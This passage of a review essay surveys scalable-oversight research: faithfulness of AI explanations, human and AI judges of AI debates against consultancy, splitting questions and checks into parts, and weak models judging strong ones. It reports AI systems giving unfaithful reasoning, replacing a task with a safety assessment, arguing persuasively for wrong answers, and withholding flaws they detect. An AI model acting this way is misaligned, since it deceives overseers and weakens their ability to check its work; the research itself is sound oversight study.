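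*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the parts of a question that most affected a model's answer with those its explanation mentioned, and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning that three models wrote when they failed to stay faithful to a source. GPT-4o's reasoning usually didn't mention the departure. Claude Sonnet's tended to replace the task with a safety assessment, which looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the original instruction. The overseer should therefore see the instruction next to the map.

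Other results are more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, which would favour using maps for hard questions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), AI models predicted another model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Stated reasons therefore contain information about how a model decides, though they leave a lot out.

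These measurements also have problems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision, and that a single run may be unrepresentative. Asking for a map could also change the decision, so a map made along with an answer may be weak evidence of how the model would have answered without one.

Readers also need to check the links between steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), people read AI reasoning and picked which of four earlier steps would have changed a later step if it had been missing. The paper concludes that people misread how the steps depend on each other. A map shows these links explicitly, but if the AI supplies them, the reader still can't tell whether the later step depended on the earlier one.

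Freedman and colleagues base the verdict on the map, which makes the final calculation faithful but leaves open where the arguments and scores came from. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) tried building the map from a model's internal states instead. Each node is the model's state at one word and one layer of the network, and its score shows how strongly that state leans towards "True" or "False". A scoring rule combines the nodes into a verdict. The map's verdicts matched those of one model up to 97% of the time, although a map can match a model's verdicts without reaching them the same way. Strong disagreement among the middle layers was also a warning sign that the model's answer was false. But the nodes contain no statements about the world, so a person has no claims to check.

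## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

People who read an AI system's reasoning as a map had to find the errors themselves, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to point them out. Since 2022, several experiments have tested whether having an opponent helps human judges pick the right answer. In all of them, the judge read a flat transcript or a set of arguments side by side, then gave a verdict on the whole question. Nobody gave judges a tree to explore or asked them to rule on a single disputed claim, as the theorems about debate assume. The experiments therefore test whether hearing an opponent helps judges, but not whether structuring the argument does.

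### Stories the judge hasn't read

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The workers could always search the story. In some rounds they also saw short quotes that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and in others they saw both the quotes and the writers' arguments.

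The quotes helped, but the arguments added nothing. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them. Workers were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

The two arguments in each pair didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They used only 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Accuracy was slightly lower with the arguments and rebuttals than with quotes alone, but the difference wasn't significant.

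In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a story they could not read. Two people who had read it defended opposing answers, and the judge saw only their arguments and the quotes they chose, which software verified. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single consultant, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, belonged to New York University's debate team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

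Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story, but AI models did all the arguing. To make each model more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of every argument and used the version that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges explained their verdicts and agreed with one another.

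| Who argued, and what the judge could see | Judges right with debate | Judges right in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers, one round; story available for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% (quotes only) |
| Hired writers, two rounds; story available for five minutes | 72% | 75% (quotes only) |
| People; story hidden | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4; story hidden | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |
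| More persuasive AI models; story hidden | 88% | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) |

The ranges in the first row reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer.

Debate looks much better in the lower half of the table, but those studies also used a different baseline. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotes from both sides, while the two later studies compared it with a single adviser, who had no reason to quote anything that supported the other answer. Neither later study's main comparison included judges who saw both sides' quotes without the arguments, so some of the ten-point gain may come from the extra evidence, which a developer could provide without a debate.

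The ten-point gain with human debaters is also less certain than it looks. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, so the debate and consultancy sessions differ in date and participants. The result is only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and that calculation treats all the sessions as independent.

Debate had no advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 made the arguments, apparently because an opponent is most useful against skilled deception and GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a right one. When human advisers defended a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

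Both judges and honest debaters contributed to wrong verdicts in the human debates. In 38% of these cases, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before the honest debater could answer a lie. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. A debate could have more than one of these faults. Better debaters would leave out important evidence less often, but they would presumably also be better at lying.

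Khan and colleagues found that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers led to less accurate verdicts. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that this judge accepted the adviser's answer too often, about 90% of the time. A later study with a better-calibrated AI judge still found that stronger debaters improved accuracy.

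### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They rated specific claims as true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks do. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the advisers, and judges could question them during three rounds. There were 448 debates and 448 sessions with an adviser.

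| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptics, where the difference wasn't significant. The lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of their debates.

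The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so a person's general view of the pandemic barely predicted how well they would judge a particular claim. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a false belief than one would expect from how participants were recruited.

Consultancy also made judges overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.34 after consultancy and 0.23 after debate. Lower is better, and a judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25.

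In the preprint, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. In the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues report that human judges had a 4 to 10 point advantage with debate across COVID-19 and climate claims. The COVID-19 advantage was 10 points, so the climate advantage was presumably smaller.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

The adviser in consultancy has to defend a wrong answer half the time. An AI system that chose its own answers would be right more often than that, at least on questions people can check today, so the comparison may make debate look better than it is. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case, in which a system deliberately tries to sound right even when it is wrong. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, and the systems learn to sound right if the raters can't tell true answers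 from false ones.

The COVID-19 sessions show how much the objection matters. Rahman and colleagues published consultancy results separately for right and wrong advisers. The last row combines them:

| Consultancy judges who ended up right | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right at the start | 90% | 49% |
| Judge wrong at the start | 75% | 19% |
| All judges | 84% | 37% |

If the adviser is right with probability *r*, judges are right with probability of about 0.37 + 0.47*r*. Consultancy therefore matches debate's 70% accuracy when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time, but they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer. Debate may therefore be unnecessary when the only goal is to get accurate answers from a fairly reliable system.

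But an overseer also wants to know when the system is wrong. Consultancy judges accepted 63% of wrong answers, while debate judges chose the wrong answer 30% of the time. However, debate judges rejected more right answers than consultancy judges did, 30% against 16%.

For training, the gap between how often judges reward right and wrong answers matters most. In consultancy, judges accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 points. In debate, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a gap of 40 points. These gaps don't depend on how often the adviser is right, and assigning sides at random is a sensible way to measure them. However, an AI system that picks its own side might be more convincing when wrong than one assigned a side, because it may have been misled by evidence that would also mislead a judge.

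In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested advisers closer to the ones the critics have in mind. Their experiment used "open consultancy", in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger, who proposed the term, also wanted developers to train the system to be as convincing as possible, which would make it a harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues did not train their system this way.

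In one experiment, 192 people received difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and were told that the system was usually but not always right. Half the participants discussed GPT-4's answer with it, while the other half first read its arguments for both answers. The arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but made no difference overall. GPT-4 was wrong on only one question in four, so a loss a third as large on the other questions would cancel the gain.

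In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, half of them with a research plan from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. So even people who can look things up may trust a system more than they should.

The researchers also re-examined a more hopeful study from 2022, in which people who chatted with an AI model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have succeeded by answering what they knew and trusting the model on everything else, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

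Another comparison method, "double consultancy", gives the judge a separate adviser for each answer, and the advisers never respond to each other. According to Recchia and colleagues, this was the strongest comparison method in a study that trained AI models to debate. If human judges did as well with it as with debate, the benefit of debate would come from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

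### The largest experiment so far

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with human judges, by some of the researchers who had earlier found an advantage for the second speaker. In it, 507 people each judged one session. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and judges read three short rounds. Neither side had a hidden document or verified quotes, so judges couldn't rely on confirmed evidence as they could in the QuALITY debates. The researchers used each debate in both speaking orders, so order can't explain the results, though it might explain those of the detective debates.

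Participants first chose between two general statements, one true and one false, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research and gave up. After the debate or consultancy, most participants chose between the same specific statements again, but one group answered a question about a related claim instead. Two groups then discussed the debate, and the table shows their results from before that discussion.

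| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(These groups add up to 493 people.)

Of these changes, only the 16-point gain in the second row is significant after correction for the number of tests. It probably overstates the effect, because that group happened to start unusually low. The last two groups had read the same kind of debate and hadn't yet talked to anyone, so it is reasonable to add them in. The combined gain is smaller but more convincing. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16.

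The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy in the first two rows differs by 9 points, with an interval from about −6 to 24. The two methods differed more clearly in how they changed people's minds. Consultancy changed 34 of 80 people's answers, 16 for the better, while debate changed 23 of 92, 19 for the better. About half of the changes under consultancy were improvements, as one would expect if people follow an adviser who is right half the time. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

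Debate reduced the effect of people's starting beliefs but did not eliminate it. In the second row, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people who had chosen the true general statement, and from 20% to 44% among those who had chosen the false one. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 42 points to 26, but the second group was still wrong more often than right. People who chose the true statement may also have known more about the subject, which could explain part of the gap.

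Carro and colleagues suggest that people applied what they learned to related claims, because the second and third groups finished with almost the same accuracy. For example, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic passenger flights once existed may well use this to answer another question about Concorde. But the experiment is too small to show this. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, and the third group didn't improve significantly.

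The task was also very different from overseeing advanced AI. Most of the statements were about simple facts that a person could look up in a minute, but the rules forbade looking them up. No experts checked the statements. The experiment shows that people can often tell which of two confident AI systems is right about an unfamiliar fact, but it doesn't test whether people can follow a long argument.

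### Votes and discussions

The study got its best result by combining judges' votes. The researchers sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met, and counted each group's votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are significant, but after the debate the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority (47 against 45), so the study can't show that weighting by confidence helps.

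Condorcet's jury theorem explains why votes improved more than individuals did. If three people err independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Majority voting exaggerates individuals' tendency to be right or wrong. If each person is right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, the majority is right 47% of the time. If each is right 59% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time, very close to the groups' actual accuracy. The debate raised individuals' accuracy above 50%, and voting made the groups more accurate than their members.

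A vote amplifies errors in the same way. Groups in which most members had started from the false general statement were right only 42% of the time after the debate, or 44% with weighted votes. Adding more judges of this kind would lower accuracy further. If each is right 44.4% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 101 would be right only about one time in eight. A larger group of voters therefore converges on the right answer only if the debate has persuaded most of them that it is right.

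Discussing the debate after answering did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Of the 127 participants, 13 changed their answers, 6 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. Average confidence rose by 5 points. In the other condition, each person talked with two AI judges that defended opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both conditions, people mostly kept their answers and became more confident in them.

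Judges' confidence is still worth recording before they talk to each other. Among judges who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and check the rest more closely. But stated confidence needs discounting, because in Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

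### When AI judges confer

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges. These judges often already answered correctly when they read alone and had no instructions about what to believe. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but made no significant difference to the accuracy of four other commercial models. Three small open models became less accurate, one of them significantly, partly because they tended to choose whichever argument came first.

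The researchers set up panels of AI judges, told each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, and gave one side a majority of one. Each of the first panels consisted of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Panels that voted after the debate were 54% accurate, and discussion without having to agree left accuracy at about 50%. When the judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell significantly, from 49% to 44%.

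Many of the panels lost in that drop may have been deadlocked rather than mistaken. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 of 386 panels, and the net loss from forced consensus was 19 panels. Most of the panels that went from right to wrong had a majority with the true belief. This is easy to explain if a stubborn minority blocked agreement, but hard to explain if judges were simply giving in to the majority. An overseer could treat a deadlock as a reason to investigate.

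The individual answers show conformity more clearly. Judges in the minority switched sides 25% of the time when they didn't have to agree and 54% when they did, while judges in the majority switched 8% and 5% of the time. In panels of identical judges, minorities with the true belief gave up a right answer somewhat more often than minorities with the false belief accepted one (26% against 18% in panels of three). This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that true beliefs had an advantage.

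Diverse panels, which mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile, did better. Judges in the minority still switched sides, but more often when they were wrong. In panels of seven, 28% of those with the false belief switched to the right answer, while 11% of those with the true belief abandoned it. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 51% to 48%.

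Conformity may explain part of this improvement too. The diverse panels were more accurate before anyone spoke, probably because some of the models resisted the false belief they had been given. When most judges start out right, following the majority makes a panel more accurate. The researchers also changed the models and the profiles together, so the results don't show which kind of diversity matters. Counting the judges' votes before they talk might keep the benefit of diversity and avoid the conformity, but the study didn't test voting with diverse panels.

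## Experiments in which a question is split into parts

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people who each see only a small piece of a task can reach a sound result together, which none of the debate experiments did. Its experiments with human participants covered solving problems first and judging arguments later.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

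*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in autumn 2018 in which volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and a shared code editor, then someone who had not seen the earlier work took over. One simple puzzle was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle.

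The 103 players solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, but they spent only 48 hours in total, or little more than an hour per puzzle. According to Ought (2018), a progress report with slightly lower totals, some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone either. No comparison group worked in the usual way, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well splitting a question works.

The longest chain had 41 players and never reached the answer, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody fixed. A player had to understand both the puzzle and the program to find the error, and ten minutes wasn't enough. One player recalled that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes, which could take the whole shift to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

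In 2018 Ought also tried splitting questions into trees of subquestions. Participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, by passing subquestions to each other, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few questions, but Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

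### An honest expert and a dishonest one

In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work of answering questions to splitting up the work of checking answers. Experts or AI systems may already be able to produce good answers, which leaves only the checking. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new task. Two experts who had read a critic's review of an album answered a question such as what the critic thought of it. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick a judge, who had to choose between the two answers and could read at most 650 characters.

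The judge could ask up to six further questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge with the same reading limit chose between their answers, asking more questions if necessary. This continued until a judge could decide without asking any.

Ought couldn't show that the method worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced a verdict. To keep trees finite, the researchers had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, as in debate. They also began giving the same assignment to several people and counting votes, so that one person's mistake couldn't let the dishonest expert win.

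### Judging film reviews one step at a time

The closest human test of whether argument trees lead to true conclusions is Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. They then built a tree supporting the claim, even if they believed it was false, with quotes from the review at the bottom. A second reader added quotes meant to undermine each step.

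This is a simplified version of a tree for a false claim, without the quotes:

- The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the world although China banned the film. *(the claim)*
  - The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
  - The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
  - The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
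  - The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judges hadn't read the review, and each judgement concerned a single step. Some judges saw one of the four lower claims with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the top claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all four lower claims were. At least four people judged each step, and the tree passed only if every step passed.

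| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a two-level tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The trees seem to have helped. Claims that passed were usually true, but more than half of the true claims failed.

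The 69% is also optimistic, because Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, separately for each row. The rule it chose for two-level trees came close to giving every judge a veto, since one estimate well below 23% on any step was normally enough to reject a tree. Two other rules Ought tried on the same judgements gave 59% and 55%. A strict rule helped because people tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false, so a simple majority vote would have passed many bad steps.

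Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to testing the effect of splitting, because judges in the second row saw the whole of a short argument. With about 50 trees, the difference between 65% and 69% is far too small to support a conclusion, and some judges in the third row had more text to base their decisions on. Nobody read a complete two-level tree, so the experiment can't show whether the mistakes came from splitting the tree or from the tree itself.

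To examine the errors, the researchers used a more lenient rule, under which nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. For eight of the nine false claims, judges had overlooked missing evidence. In the tree about the Chinese film, for example, the reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading, but none of the four lower claims linked this pleasure to politics. The second reader couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotes, and a quote couldn't show that the link was missing.

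Other false claims passed because a quote meant something different in context. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the clues were scattered through the review and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

Half of the true claims that failed had ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a paragraph of a review may show that a film is good even though no single sentence praises it. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve failures, and better quality control could reduce these mistakes. Ought proposed deeper trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the rebutter's own words, but had tested none of these.

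The researchers' next goal was to show that accuracy rises with depth. Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, is a forum post about the results. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, found nothing more recent and asked in a comment on the post what had become of the work. Ought had moved on to forecasting and to Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### Summarising books in pieces

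OpenAI built a much larger tree in which AI models did most of the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels, following the idea behind iterated amplification. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two, which they could do at any level without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each training example would have cost over 50 times as much if people had needed to read the whole book first.

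"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its model on 40 popular books from 2020, which the model hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

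Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks, because errors at each level carried over to the next. EleutherAI measured the same effect when GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic one step at a time. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the problems still helped, since the model got only 15%, 4% and 2% right when it answered directly. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors, but even rare errors accumulate over a long chain of steps.

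### How a dance becomes a marriage proposal

Wu and colleagues describe a mistake that shows why checking every part may not be enough. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The model wrote that this was a marriage proposal. Only the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance.

The person who checks that summary compares it only with the passage, and it looks like a fair reading. At the next level, the model combines the summary with about ten others. If the combined summary mentions the proposal again, the next checker compares it with the summaries below it and finds it accurate. The whole-book summary could then contain an engagement that never happened, although each checker did the job correctly. The main mistake was to cut the text between the words and the dance, and no checker was asked to judge the cut. Wu and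 colleagues found that moving the cuts did change the summaries significantly.

Such an error may even spread more easily than the truth, because a proposal is important enough to appear in every higher-level summary, while a dance would soon be omitted.

Dividing the text in better places would help with the dance but not with Elizabeth Bennet's slow change of mind about Mr Darcy. Wu and colleagues point out that love or resentment can build up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The theme is then lost in the first round of summaries, wherever the text is divided. Mystery novels pose a similar problem, because the importance of an early detail may become clear only at the end.

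There are several possible remedies:

- **Pass context along.** The model already saw summaries of earlier passages when it had room for them. That helps only if the relevant detail is in those summaries, and it gives each checker more to read.
- **Let a model learn where to cut.** Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule and thought a learned one might avoid some errors, though not the loss of scattered themes.
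- **Trace claims back.** A reader who doubts the engagement can follow it down the tree to the original passage. The reader has to be suspicious first, and then has to read beyond that passage.
- **Use copies of one AI model.** A developer could work out a careful routine once and give it to every copy, whereas Ought's volunteers were often strangers learning as they went. But identical copies might all misread the passage in the same way.

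### Splitting off one flaw at a time

Another approach leaves the answer whole and has an AI system point out particular flaws, so the person has to check only whether each criticism is right. William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's film review experiment, tested this at OpenAI. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of a text. Some participants also saw eight criticisms from an AI model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

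People with this help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. The summaries' authors considered nearly the same share of criticisms valid (71% with help, 73% without), so the extra criticisms weren't just nitpicking. In the hardest test, each summary contained a planted flaw that was difficult to spot, and people found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

That is a large improvement, but people with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model was also better at recognising that an answer was bad than at explaining why, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap closed as models got bigger. An AI system may therefore detect a flaw but leave it out of its criticisms, making them incomplete in the same way as a fault tree with missing branches.

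### The advantage of keeping parts apart

Losing context can help when the context is misleading. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model from Anthropic answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in different ways. In one, it wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In another, it wrote subquestions and answered them in a single text. In a third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh session, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers.

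The researchers then tested how much the final answer depended on the written reasoning. They planted mistakes in the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and they added misleading cues to the question, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by planted mistakes | Accuracy lost to misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
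| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate sessions | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions was enough to make the final answer depend on it much more. This helps an overseer, who gains little from checking reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on, but it also means that a mistake in one part is more likely to make the final answer wrong. Only the separate sessions protected against misleading cues, because the model couldn't see the user's suggestion while answering a subquestion.

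The separation lowered accuracy by about four points. When the model saw the same worked examples but wrote no reasoning, it scored 79.7%, so separate sessions kept only about a third of the benefit of reasoning. They also don't remove every bias, because the model still sees the full question when it chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. A misleading cue can still affect the split or lead the model to ignore a subanswer that doesn't fit.

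### Reducing a dispute to its crux

Two AI systems that disagree can look for the crux, the one point on which their disagreement depends, instead of deciding in advance how to split the question. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, most at graduate level. They chose questions on which two models had given different answers and one was right. In each of up to five rounds, the models read each other's arguments, identified the crux and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. A judge then read the exchange and gave the verdict. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

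The judges were two weaker AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part. The table shows how often the final answer was right:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
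| Always trusting the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement over debate of 12.9 percentage points (written as "12.9%"), from 49.2% to 62.1%, or about a quarter more correct verdicts. But debate was a weak baseline, since picking one of the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time. The gain over letting both models argue separately was only five points, and it came entirely from the second pair. On average, a judge who always trusted the stronger model would have done slightly better than with any of the other methods, though an overseer would first have to know which model was stronger.

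The judges also did very little checking. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions in every set. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases and had to settle a dispute only 12 times. The method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the two models agree on the right answer, so the experiment barely tests whether a weak judge can rule on a crux.

Sometimes the models persuaded each other of the wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, the first pair's discussions led to correct verdicts 38% of the time, compared with 57% when the same models argued separately. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, though that comparison included only the first pair.

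Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer, and expect a dishonest model to be about as dangerous in their method as in a debate. It could be more dangerous, because GPT-4o gave up its answer in 86% of its moves, including many when it had been right. A dishonest partner might only need to keep insisting until GPT-4o gave in, and the judge would then almost always accept the result.

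## Experiments with AI models as judges

Many researchers replace the human judge with a weaker AI model because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people could supply. A model is also easier to control. Researchers can show the same judge thousands of debates without it learning from them, and they can widen the gap in ability between debaters and judge by using a weaker judge.

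Using a weak model in place of a human judge assumes that the model makes roughly the same mistakes a person would. That is doubtful, since in the study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped the people but not most of the AI judges. Like the experiments with human judges, nearly all of those with AI judges use flat transcripts rather than branching arguments.

### Debate compared with no help at all

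*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers without help, and that depended on what the judge lacked:

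- On reading questions where only the debaters saw the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.
- On questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate than without it.

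Debate therefore seems to have worked mostly by passing information to the judge. An overseer of advanced AI may have all the documents but lack the skill to assess them, which is closer to the second case. The debaters' training had also encouraged honesty, which may have handicapped the one defending the wrong answer.

The researchers also looked at cases in which the AI system defended the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to be convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the system, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones, much like the people who judged claims about COVID-19.

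### A wider gap in ability

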